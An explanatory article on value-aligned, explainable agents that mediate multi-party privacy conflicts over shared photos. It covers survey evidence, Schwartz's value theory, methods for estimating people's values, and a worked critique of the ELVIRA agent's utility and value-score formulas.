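# Value-aligned, explainable agents that mediate decisions among several people

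## The problem: one decision, several people who disagree

A mediating agent is a program that helps several people reach one decision by considering what each of them wants. A value-aligned agent also considers their moral values, and an explainable one gives each person the reasons for its choice. In *Value-Aligned and Explainable Agents for Collective Decision Making*, Mosca (2020) proposed agents with both properties for online services where one user's choice determines what happens to other people's data. Examples include shared folders and smart devices, but most of the research concerns photographs on social networks. More recently, the same problem has come up for language-model assistants that a team uses at the same time.

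Three friends, Alice, Bob and Charlie, are in a photograph that Alice wants to post, but they disagree about who should see it. In *Value-driven Collaborative Privacy Decision Making*, Mosca, Such and McBurney write each person's preferred sharing policy as a pair ⟨d, i⟩. Here d is the greatest distance allowed, counted in friendship links, and i is the minimum closeness of every link along the way, on a scale that might run from 1 for an acquaintance to 5 for a best friend. Alice wants ⟨2, 2⟩, which extends to friends of friends as long as no link is a mere acquaintance. Bob wants ⟨1, 3⟩, which includes only his own reasonably close friends. Charlie wants ⟨3, 4⟩, which allows a greater distance than either of the others but requires close friendship at every link. In this example, five other people, D, E, F, G and I, are near enough in the network that the choice of policy could affect whether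 they see the photograph.

| Person | Preferred policy | Others it admits | If the audience cannot be exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | ⟨2, 2⟩ | D, E, F, G, I | rather too narrow |
| Bob | ⟨1, 3⟩ | D, G | rather too wide |
| Charlie | ⟨3, 4⟩ | G, I | rather too narrow |

In *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such and Criado (2015) test for conflicts by assigning 1 to each viewer a person's policy admits and 0 to each viewer it does not. A viewer is in conflict if any two of the people deciding assign that viewer different numbers. For viewers D, E, F, G and I, Alice's policy yields (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), Bob's (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and Charlie's (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so they disagree about everyone except G. The friends can't settle this by adopting the strictest policy, because Bob's has the shortest reach while Charlie's requires the closest relationship. Combining those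 two limits gives ⟨1, 4⟩, a policy none of the three chose.

On most platforms nobody makes this comparison. Such and Criado wrote in 2015 that only the uploader could set a photo's audience, and Seymour and Rader (2024), in *Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces and LLMs*, still described one person deciding as the norm. If Alice posts the picture under her own policy, E and F see it even though both her friends would have excluded them. Bob and Charlie can remove their name tags, flag the photo or ask Alice to take it down, but others may already have seen it. People therefore use informal channels outside the platform, as Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Potential of Mediation Chatbots for Mitigating Multiparty Privacy Conflicts*. Seymour and Rader blame the habit of designing for one user with one account on one device. They add that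 data-protection law mostly assumes one person facing one company and barely provides for data that a group produces.

### How often such conflicts occur and how they end

The main evidence on real cases comes from a survey reported in *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017). It covered 1,033 people in the United States, recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of these, 496 answered as uploaders and 537 as co-owners, meaning people with a stake in a photo that somebody else had posted. The questionnaire asked about each person's most recent conflict, to avoid over-representing dramatic cases.

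Almost everyone (99.3 per cent) reported a conflict, but this is weak evidence of how often conflicts happen, since the questions began by asking for one. The dates are more informative. Thirty per cent of respondents placed their last conflict within the past month and 66 per cent within the past year. Asked separately, 53 per cent of co-owners said that a shared photo of them had made them unhappy at least once in the previous two months, and 39 per cent of uploaders had noticed such unhappiness in others. These answers fit poorly with the dates, since only 44 per cent of all respondents placed their last conflict within the past six months. The mismatch is probably because people misremembered, and the rates are best treated as rough. In the same two months, 42 per cent of co-owners had also been happy about a posted photo at least five times.

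Most of the conflicts were small. On a scale from 1 (not severe) to 5 (very severe), about 70 per cent of uploaders and of co-owners chose 1 or 2, and about one in ten chose 4 or 5. Many of the severe cases involved drinking or parties. The people in the photos were mostly close to one another. Of the relationships, 41 per cent were between family members, 40 per cent were between friends, and only 2 per cent were between co-workers.

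How the conflicts ended is more troubling than how severe they were. In about three quarters of the cases, either somebody removed the photo or nobody did anything about it. Respondents considered the conflict resolved in all 338 cases of removal, but unresolved in about 70 per cent of the cases where nobody acted. They also considered it resolved in all 31 cases where the uploader posted another picture, cropped somebody out or blurred a face. Only twelve conflicts ended with a restriction on who could see the photo. A mediating agent would look for an audience somewhere between the parties' wishes, but people rarely arrived at one by themselves. Such and colleagues suggest that many people do not know the alternatives.

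More than half of the co-owners (53 per cent) never complained, and a third of those who kept quiet did not want to upset anyone. Ninety per cent of uploaders had not asked for permission or comment beforehand, though about a third of all uploaders wished afterwards that they had. Uploaders considered 86 per cent of conflicts resolved, and co-owners 54 per cent. The two groups described different photographs, so these figures are not two views of the same conflicts, and uploaders could not report conflicts that co-owners never mentioned. Counting only the co-owners who complained narrows the gap but does not close it, as 74 per cent of them thought the matter resolved.

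People who were not in the picture made 23 per cent of the complaints to uploaders. Parents objected to photos of their children, and one man was embarrassed by a shot taken through the cracked windscreen of his car. This complicates the design of any mediator, because it has to identify everyone concerned before it can weigh their wishes. Most of the methods that Such and colleagues reviewed take the list of people as given.

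The participants were American and answered from memory, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But removal and doing nothing were so much more common than compromise that small errors of memory could not explain the difference.

### Preferences, utilities, values and norms

A preference is a person's ranking of the options in a particular decision. Alice ranks ⟨2, 2⟩ first for this photo, and she would rather lose a few viewers than gain unwanted ones. Her ranking could be different for another photo.

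A ranking does not show how much is at stake, so an agent also needs a utility, a number for how much a person gains or loses from an option. In *Towards a Value-driven Explainable Agent for Collective Privacy*, Mosca, Such and McBurney (2020) assume that people gain when those they want to reach get access, and lose when those people do not or when somebody they wanted to keep out gets in. Suppose the proposed compromise is ⟨2, 3⟩, which admits D, G and I. Alice gains from all three but loses because E and F are left out. Charlie gains from G and I but loses from D, whom he wanted to keep out. Bob gains from D and G. He had left out I, but since he prefers an audience that is too wide to one that is too narrow, admitting I may bother him little or even please him. The size of these gains and losses depends on further choices, such as whether a close friend counts for more than a distant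 one.

Moral values are more lasting. They are aims, such as security or benevolence, by which a person judges many different decisions, and a value order ranks them by importance to that person. Mosca and her co-authors take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values comes with questionnaires to measure a person's value order. An option promotes the values it serves and demotes those it works against. Applying this to photographs requires deciding what each value means there. In the earlier model by Mosca and colleagues, power means keeping to one's own policy, security means choosing the most restrictive one, and benevolence means being open to a proposal from a close friend. If Alice gives up ⟨2, 2⟩ for Bob's ⟨1, 3⟩, she promotes benevolence and security and demotes power. Whether that is a good trade by her own standards depends on her value order,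 so it can't be judged from her utility alone.

A norm is a rule about what someone ought or ought not to do in a given situation. Groups of friends make their own norms. In the 2017 survey, 58 per cent of uploaders and 51 per cent of co-owners said they agreed on rules of thumb for sharing, and the questionnaire's example was a promise not to photograph one's friends at certain events. If Alice had made such a promise about the evening she took her picture, it would bind her regardless of her preferences or utility. Norms are also narrower than values. "No photos from Bob's birthday" doesn't cover photos from the beach, while a concern for security applies to both.

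### Five requirements and one assumption

Mosca drew up five requirements for a program that resolves such conflicts. It should be explainable, so that people can understand both the solution and its effects. Charlie should be able to learn why D can see him, for example. It should also be adaptable, because privacy preferences vary between people and, for the same person, between contexts. A default of "friends only" for every photo fails this requirement, even if it is sensible on average.

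It should also be role-neutral ("role-agnostic" in Mosca's wording), treating everyone affected alike, whoever started or controls the decision. If Bob had uploaded the photo instead of Alice, with all three wishes unchanged, the outcome should be the same. Mosca argues for this because the unequal control of uploaders and co-owners is itself among the main causes of conflict. The survey supports at least the claim that control is unequal, since a co-owner can do little more than remove a tag without contacting the uploader.

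The last two requirements are that the program be driven by utility, because people stand to gain or lose personally from a shared photo, and by values, because people weighing a compromise also consider how it affects others. The evidence for the values requirement is ambiguous. The co-owners who kept quiet so as not to upset anyone may have been considerate, or they may have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation. One said they "didn't want to get on people's bad side", which sounds like a mix of both motives.

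Mosca does not think the list is complete, but she holds that each of the five properties is necessary for adequate support. The survey cannot establish this, because removing the photo satisfied the respondents in every case, even though removal ignores what the uploader loses and needs no explanation. The survey does support the weaker claim that people lack good options between removing the photo and doing nothing. Experiments would be needed to show whether an agent must have all five properties to provide those options.

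The requirements rest on the assumption that the people involved are cooperative. Mosca bases this on the 2017 findings that uploaders were generally willing to change a photo's audience once they learned of the trouble it caused, and wished they had known sooner. The assumption excludes revenge porn and cyberbullying, which she calls rare but more severe and meant to address later. Some uploaders were uncooperative in milder cases too. Of the 257 co-owners who complained, 81 reported that the uploader did nothing, and most of those 81 considered the conflict unresolved. The agent also needs people to be honest, because if it takes stated preferences at face value, anyone who overstates theirs can mislead it. Charlie, for example, could claim to want nobody to see the photo in the hope that the agent would propose a compromise.

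### Who the agent works for

Mosca's design gives each person their own agent, which deals with the other people's agents on its owner's behalf. ELVIRA, the agent her project produced, works this way and scores each option by the owner's utility and values.

Such and Criado instead use a neutral mediator that compares everyone's policies. If the policies conflict, it holds the photo back and proposes a solution, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If anyone refuses, the friends have to negotiate by other means. A language model could fill the same role in conversation. Seymour and Rader imagine four friends, Ada, Max, Sam and Chi, discussing a photo from a night out with a chatbot. Chi does not want strangers to see her, while Sam wants to show the picture to colleagues. The chatbot suggests sharing the full photo with mutual friends and a version with Chi cropped out with their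 individual friends and Sam's colleagues. No choice of ⟨d, i⟩ could express this option. Ada, Chi and Max agree. Seymour and Rader present the scene as an example of consensus, although the script includes no reply from Sam.

In the remaining arrangement, everybody shares one assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a principal, a person on whose behalf the assistant acts and whose instructions it takes. The assistant would hear from Alice, Bob and Charlie separately, and might know things about D that Charlie had told it in confidence. In an office, its principals would also differ in rank. A chief executive's instruction may rightly override an engineer's, so the assistant cannot simply adopt the rule that everyone counts alike.

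## Finding out what each person values

A mediating agent has to know how Alice ranks her values to judge a compromise by her standards. ELVIRA, like many value-aligned agents, relies on Schwartz's theory for this. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) derives ten basic values from three universal human needs: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that hurt others.

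The ten values form a circle. A single action can usually serve two neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. Schwartz reports finding this structure in samples from 67 countries. People differ much more in which values they put first than in which values they find hard to pursue together.

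In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, and a later version of his ten-value theory has 19. ELVIRA uses only the four directions, which can be ranked in 24 ways, compared with more than 3.6 million for ten values.

### From 21 answers to a value order

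The shortest of Schwartz's own questionnaires, the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, consists of two-sentence portraits of people. One describes somebody who finds it important to be loyal to friends and wants to devote themselves to those close to them. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz used portraits because people can recognise their values in somebody else even if they have never put them into words. Nine out of ten respondents finish in two to five minutes.

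The German social-science institute GESIS publishes the scoring rules. The scorer reverses the answers where necessary, so that 6 means "very much like me", and then averages the answers for each value. Universalism has three portraits and every other value has two. If Alice gives 6 and 5 to the two benevolence portraits, her benevolence score is 5.5. The table shows invented results for her and Bob.

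| Value | Aim | Alice's score | Alice, centred | Bob's score | Bob, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | welfare of people one is close to | 5.5 | +1.5 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | 5.0 | +1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | 5.0 | +1.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Hedonism | pleasure | 4.5 | +0.5 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Security | safety and stability | 4.5 | +0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
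| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Achievement | success by social standards | 3.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking rules | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Power | status and control | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

Bob rates almost everything high, averaging 5.0 over all 21 answers, while Alice averages 4.0. By raw scores, security matters more to Bob (5.0) than to Alice (4.5). Centring corrects for the difference in averages by subtracting each person's average from their scores, which puts security at 0.0 for Bob and +0.5 for Alice. This assumes that a high average reflects how someone uses the scale rather than how much they care overall. Subtracting the same number from all of one person's scores doesn't change the order of their values, so an agent that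 uses only the order can skip centring. An agent that compares how strongly Alice and Bob hold a value needs it.

Grouping the ten values into four directions also requires deciding where hedonism belongs. If it counts towards openness to change, as in Schwartz's 2021 account, Alice's averages are 5.25 for self-transcendence, 4.5 for openness to change, 3.17 for conservation and 3.0 for self-enhancement. If it counts towards self-enhancement instead, that direction rises to 3.5 and overtakes conservation. Self-enhancement would also overtake conservation if Alice had marked a single power answer one box higher, even with hedonism left under openness to change. The top of her order is fairly secure, but the order of the bottom two directions is very uncertain.

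Real answers are also imprecise. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, shows how closely the answers to one value's portraits go together, with a maximum of 1. Among the 54,673 participants in the 2012 European Social Survey, it ranged from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement. GESIS attributes the low figures to the small number of portraits and a deliberate choice to cover different sides of each value. The survey was built for averages over thousands of respondents, where such errors largely cancel out, but they do not cancel out when an agent relies on one woman's answers to help decide about one photo.

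General values are also poor predictors of particular acts. In the same data, the correlations between the ten values and volunteering for a charity all lay between −0.08 and 0.06. GESIS counts them as support for the theory, because their signs mostly follow the circle as predicted. But a mediating agent has to judge individual people correctly, and correlations this small give it almost no help.

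### Which values the decision involves

A questionnaire covers only part of what an agent has to find out. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides the work into three processes. Identification establishes which values are relevant to the setting, estimation establishes how each person ranks them, and aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group. The group ranking might be the one closest to the majority's, or the one that stays as close as possible to the most dissatisfied person's. The second option protects minorities, but a single false report can shift the result considerably.

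Identification, the step of working out which values matter in a setting, is easy to overlook because Schwartz's list already exists. Liscio and colleagues consider such lists too generic for practical use and want the people affected to help draw up a list for the setting. The choice of list can change what an agent concludes about what else a person wants. For example, one man in the 2017 survey was embarrassed by a photograph taken through his cracked windscreen. In Schwartz's original theory, preserving one's public image belongs to power, together with wealth and authority, so an agent would record his embarrassment as a wish for status or control. The 19-value version has a separate value, "face", for maintaining one's image and avoiding humiliation, and places it between self-enhancement and conservation.

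When a result seems wrong, an agent can also check each of the three processes for the error. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated ranking of values differs sharply from the group's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the agent may have misread her behaviour. If she disputes that she differs from the group, the aggregation also needs to be rechecked. Her agent would investigate by asking her why she supported a particular proposal, because people find concrete questions easier to answer than abstract ones about their priorities.

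### When choices and reasons disagree

Liscio and colleagues doubt that questionnaires reflect real behaviour, because the answers are hypothetical. Schwartz answers this kind of objection with studies in which value scores correlate with voting, consumer purchases and doctors' choice of specialty. An agent that mediates real decisions has better evidence in what people choose and the reasons they give, but the choices and reasons may point to different values. Suppose Alice insists on her own policy, which looks like self-enhancement, but explains that a wider audience would let Bob's old classmates see how well he is doing.

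*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) addresses such conflicts using data from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 gave at least one written reason. Annotators marked the values expressed in the reasons, and the researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

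The simplest estimate of a person's values uses only their choices. A table records which values are relevant to which options, based on how often participants mentioned a value when explaining an option. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the options it is relevant to. In one example from the paper, a citizen gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it scores 100. Cooperation scores 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

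Suppose this citizen also explains two of her choices. She gave 20 points to letting residents act for themselves, and mentions only cooperation. She gave another 20 to concentrating large-scale generation in a few places, and mentions only the landscape. She doesn't mention cost-effectiveness in either explanation, although it ranks above both of these values in her estimated order. One method in the paper treats this omission as a sign that the table was wrong about her, and marks cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to those two options for her. Its score drops to 60, which moves it from first place to a tie with leadership, behind cooperation with 80 and nature with 70. Another method would break the tie if she had mentioned one of the two tied values anywhere and not the other.

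Giving priority to reasons rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. If Alice values security, she should mention it when she explains herself. But the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often decide by intuition and find respectable reasons afterwards. Liscio and colleagues answer that they are concerned with deliberate valuing in support of public participation, and do not claim to model how people reach moral decisions. This answer is fair for a consultation but weaker for friends arguing about a photo, because they all have an interest in sounding considerate.

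The methods that resolved such conflicts estimated people's value orders better than those that did not. However, human evaluators, rather than the citizens themselves, judged the estimates.

A conflict can also arise because the language software misread the reason, so the sensible response is to ask. For large groups, Liscio and colleagues propose starting with the people whose two estimates, one from choices and one from reasons, lie furthest apart. They measure this with the Kemeny distance,

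d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ − yⱼₖ|,

where x describes one ranking and y the other. Each entry is 1 if value j ranks above value k, −1 if it ranks below and 0 if they tie. Every pair of values in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, so two rankings of five values can be at most 20 apart. In the tests, this way of choosing whom to ask did about as well as standard methods and no better. With three friends the question hardly arises, since the agent can ask all of them. It should put its reading to Alice ("you want this audience for Bob's sake") and let her correct either the reading or the choice.

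### Learning from comparisons and behaviour

An agent can also learn a person's values from a series of decisions. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides this into learning what each value means in the setting and learning how much weight each person gives it. The meaning of a value is expressed as a score for how well any action or outcome serves it. An option's total worth to a person is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the value.

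Comparisons between options narrow down a person's weights. Suppose only two directions matter to Alice, self-enhancement with weight w and self-transcendence with weight 1 − w. She prefers an option that scores 0 and 1 on them to one that scores 1 and 0, so w must be below 0.5. She then prefers an option that scores 1 and 0.2 to one that scores 0.4 and 0.6. This requires 0.6w to be greater than 0.4(1 − w), so w must be above 0.4. Her two answers therefore place w between 0.4 and 0.5. Real people are less consistent, so learning programs usually treat each answer as uncertain evidence and look for the weights that make all the answers together most likely.

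Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from what somebody does rather than from their answers to questions. It searches for a set of rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best available, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If Alice always shares her photos with close friends only, she may care about security, she may be sparing her friends' feelings, or she may never have changed the default setting. The problem is worse when values tend to go together, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note of their test on choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In their other test, a firefighting scenario, the meaning of the values is the harder thing to learn. Both tests use simulated agents programmed to follow their weights, so accuracy in them could not show that the method finds the values of people, who may not have fixed weights.

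In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied learning from comparisons to real people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteer drivers take surplus food from shops to charities. Somebody has to decide which charity gets each donation, and the shortest drive may not take the food where poverty is greatest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought this decision should be made. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation, and a program learned a model from their answers. They could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever model represented them better.

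For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. Recipients earn points for their place in each ranking, and the system recommends those with the most points. This applies participants' views to thousands of decisions that they would never have time to consider themselves. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues found that the resulting policy improved the distribution of donations. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions.

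The project modelled judgements about travel time and poverty directly, without asking anyone about benevolence or security. This avoided the uncertain step from a general value to a particular decision, but the models apply only to donated food, while a value order is supposed to carry over from one kind of decision to another. The same approach seems feasible for photographs, since people share a great many of them and the same factors recur, such as who is in the picture, who would see it and how flattering it is.

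### Estimates by language models

Language models could infer people's values from what they already write, sparing them both the questionnaire and the comparisons. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested this with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average. The model then predicted their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Once the answers were combined into values, the predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. One likely reason is that people chat about only some parts of their lives. A participant pointed out that if he kept talking about his job, the system would know him only through his job.

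In a further experiment, the model answered questions as if it were the participant. The participant rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 without knowing how the model had produced it. Yun and colleagues converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

| What the model had to go on | Wealth question | Community question | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
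| A month of chat | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire scores only | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Values opposite to the person's | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

The questionnaire did almost as well as a month of conversation, although it gave the model only 19 numbers. With 20 participants and widely varying ratings, the four-point difference may be due to chance. Even random values scored 51 per cent, partly because bland, agreeable answers suit most people. The ratings also reflect both what a person thinks and how they talk, so an answer in Alice's tone could score well while misstating her priorities. The chats added concrete details, such as one participant's fear of heights, that no questionnaire would have revealed.

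Another test is whether different models rate the same person's values similarly. In *Value Faces* (2026), 12 models rated 245 conversations on the ten values from 1 to 5, and two ratings of the same value in the same conversation differed by 0.84 points on average. A difference that large would be enough to reorder many people's values. The average may overstate the problem, because a model that rates everything a little higher than another still produces the same order. It also measures only agreement between models, which could all be wrong in the same direction, as the bias towards self-direction suggests. The study's instructions are worth copying, because they tell the models to return "no data" for a value that a conversation does not touch on, and to give the lowest rating only where somebody actively rejects the value. Without the "no data" option, an agent would conclude from a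 chat about Saturday's party that Charlie is indifferent to nature.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that a single accuracy score doesn't show which values a model confuses, or in which direction. If an agent mistakes Charlie's tradition for conformity, its recommendation will probably stay the same, since the two are neighbours on the circle and both belong to conservation. But if it mistakes his benevolence for a wish for power, it will offer him the opposite of what he wants. An agent that estimates values from text should therefore be tested especially for confusions between values on opposite sides of the circle.

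### Whether asking once is enough

ELVIRA's design assumes that users state their values when they sign up and confirm or update them every few years. This makes the agent practical, since nobody would fill in a questionnaire for every photo. The assumption is based on the finding that how people rank their values stays fairly stable over a lifetime.

People's values seem to change slowly over the years. In the 2012 survey data, age correlated at 0.32 with tradition and at −0.32 with stimulation. The survey compared people of different ages at one time, so these figures may reflect differences between generations as well as ageing. Either way, they describe shifts over decades, which an update every few years would capture.

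Variation between situations is a more serious problem. Schwartz writes that people's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones. Liscio and colleagues give the example of somebody who normally puts freedom above safety but reverses the two during a pandemic. Priorities often vary in this way with photographs, because the people in them may be relatives, friends or colleagues. Alice may put benevolence first among friends but security first when her manager could see the picture. Her general ranking could therefore be stable and still be wrong for many of her photos.

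An agent that asks only once also keeps any error in the first measurement. If one wrong box on one portrait can reverse the lower half of Alice's order, the agent will repeat that mistake for years. A single questionnaire is a reasonable starting point, but the agent should show Alice the order it has recorded and revise it when her reasons for a particular photo contradict it. Schwartz notes that researchers can reword the instructions to measure values at work or within the family, so an agent could also keep a separate order for each kind of relationship. Each would take a few minutes to measure.

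## Scoring an option by one person's interests and values

Once an agent knows Alice's preferred audience and her value order, it has to work out how good each available audience is for her. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) gives each audience a single score by multiplying a utility, which depends on who gets to see the photo, by a value score, which depends on how well the audience fits Alice's moral values. Because Alice is the uploader, her agent then adds up the scores from all three friends' agents and looks for the audience with the highest total. *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (Mosca and Such, 2022) keeps this structure but changes some of the rules and tests it more widely.

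The agents score only the policies that the friends asked for and one compromise that none of them asked for. Each option can cover the original photo alone, or add a cropped or blurred version for people who would otherwise see nothing, so three friends have at most eight options. In the simulations, the software picks the compromise's distance and closeness at random between the lowest and highest values in the friends' policies. For Alice, Bob and Charlie, that means a distance from 1 to 3 and a closeness from 2 to 4. In whole numbers, and without their own three policies, the possible compromises are ⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨1, 4⟩, ⟨2, 3⟩, ⟨2, 4⟩, ⟨3, 2⟩ and ⟨3, 3⟩. An agent that drew ⟨1, 4⟩ would never consider ⟨2, 3⟩, so it would recommend the best option on its list, which may not be the best available.

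### What a person gains or loses from an audience

The calculation starts with who would see the photo. Under the 2022 rules, a viewer has to meet a policy's conditions in relation to each person involved. This matters most for Bob's policy, ⟨1, 3⟩. He chose it to reach his own friends D and G, but when applied to the whole group, it admits only people who are also direct friends of Alice and Charlie.

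For each friend, ELVIRA then sorts the possible viewers into four sets. Each viewer has a weight of i/d, where i is their closeness to that friend and d is their distance in links. A best friend with a closeness of 5 has a weight of 5, and an acquaintance's acquaintance has a weight of 0.5.

| Set | Who belongs to it | Contribution to utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted, in | people the friend wants to reach, who see the photo | + i/d |
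| Wanted, out | people the friend wants to reach, who do not see it | − α · i/d |
| Unwanted, in | people the friend did not want, who see it | app · i/d |
| Unwanted, out | people only the other friends wanted, who do not see it | app · β · i/d |

The utility is the sum of all these contributions:

u = Σ(wanted, in) i/d − α Σ(wanted, out) i/d + app · [Σ(unwanted, in) i/d + β Σ(unwanted, out) i/d].

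The number app, short for "appreciation", describes whether the friend would rather have too few viewers or too many, from −1 (strongly prefers too few) to +1 (strongly prefers too many). Alice and Charlie have −1 and Bob has +1. The numbers α and β depend on what people see if they are not shown the original. If they see nothing, α is 1 and β is 0, so missing a wanted viewer counts as a full loss and keeping out an unwanted one has no effect. If they see a cropped or blurred version, both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so a wanted viewer counts as a partial loss and an unwanted one as a partial intrusion.

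The table below shows this calculation for Alice under ⟨2, 3⟩, with the original photo only. The closeness figures are invented. For people two links away, the figure is the closeness of the weaker link.

| Viewer | Links from Alice | Closeness | i/d | Sees the photo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | yes |
| Charlie | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | yes |
| G | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | yes |
| I | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | yes |
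| D | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | yes |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | no |
| F | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | no |

Alice wants all seven people to see it. She gains 15 from the five who do and loses 3 because E and F do not, so her utility is 12. Under her own ⟨2, 2⟩, E can see it too. F still can't, because F knows Alice only through E and is therefore three links from Bob and Charlie. Alice's utility is then 17 − 1 = 16.

Bob's case shows a fault in the formula. Suppose his closeness is 5 to Alice, 4 to Charlie, 3 to D and 5 to G, all direct friends. The audience he asked for gives him a utility of 17. Under ⟨2, 3⟩, user I also sees the photo. I is two links away with a closeness of 4, which adds 2 and raises Bob's utility to 19. With an app of +1, an unwanted viewer adds as much utility as a wanted one at the same closeness and distance, so every wider audience scores higher than the one he asked for. This contradicts the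 2020 outline by Mosca and colleagues, in which unwanted viewers always lower utility. An app above 0 should probably mean that extra viewers bother Bob less than missing ones, rather than that they please him.

Bob's own policy, ⟨1, 3⟩, would be the worst for him if it were applied to the whole group. It would exclude D and G because they are two links from Alice. Bob would gain 9 from Alice and Charlie but lose 8 from D and G, leaving him with a utility of 1.

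Dividing by distance also understates the harm from some unwanted viewers, though it makes sense for wanted ones, since most people would rather reach a close friend than a distant contact. If D sees the photo, Charlie's score drops by 1.5 (a closeness of 3 divided by two links). A stranger three links away with a closeness of 1 would lower it by only 0.33, even though the stranger might be a future employer. In the imagined chatbot conversation about a night out, Chi objected to strangers in particular, and this formula would give her objection little weight.

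### From a value order to a value score

The value score uses the four directions of Schwartz's circle. A person's most important direction has a weight of 4, and the others have 3, 2 and 1. ELVIRA multiplies each weight by +1 if the option promotes that direction, −1 if it demotes it and 0 if it does neither. The sum lies between −10 and 10:

v = 4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄.

The harder part is deciding what counts as promoting a value. Mosca and Such used these rules in 2021:

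| Direction | An option promotes it by | An option demotes it by |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | being a compromise nobody asked for | being what somebody asked for |
| Conservation | being the most private one | being more public |
| Self-transcendence | being what another person asked for | ignoring what others asked for |
| Self-enhancement | being one's own preference or bringing more utility | bringing less utility |

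In Mosca and Such's 2022 example, Alice's invented questionnaire results rank self-transcendence first, followed by openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Mosca and Such count her own option, ⟨2, 2⟩, as promoting self-enhancement and demoting openness to change and self-transcendence. If conservation counts 0, the option's value score for her is −4 − 3 + 0 + 1 = −6. They count ⟨2, 3⟩ as promoting openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement, so if self-transcendence counts 0, its score is 0 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

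Some of these judgements could easily have gone the other way. Everyone who sees the photo under the compromise, ⟨2, 3⟩, would also see it under Alice's own policy, ⟨2, 2⟩, and she wants all of them to see it. The compromise therefore can't give her more utility than her own policy, whatever the closeness figures, so by the 2021 rules it should demote self-enhancement. The example makes sense if her gain is measured against having no agreement, but then nearly any option with a positive utility would promote self-enhancement. The self-transcendence judgement is also doubtful, because neither Bob nor Charlie asked for ⟨2, 3⟩. If the compromise demotes both directions, Alice's value score is −4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 0 instead of 6.

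The two papers differ on when an option promotes conservation. In the 2021 paper, only the most private option does, which rules out ⟨2, 3⟩ because ⟨1, 3⟩ reaches fewer people. In the 2022 example, ⟨2, 3⟩ promotes conservation because it is more restrictive than Alice's own policy. The newer reading seems better, because a person who cares about security would welcome a partial step towards it.

These choices affect the result more than some errors in the questionnaire do. Swapping Alice's bottom two directions, whose order was very uncertain, changes her score for ⟨2, 2⟩ from −6 to −5 and leaves her score of 6 for ⟨2, 3⟩ unchanged. Mistakes at the bottom of her ranking have little effect because the weights there are small. But the weights also assume equal steps between ranks, so they lose the information that conservation was much nearer to self-enhancement than to openness to change in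 Alice's answers.

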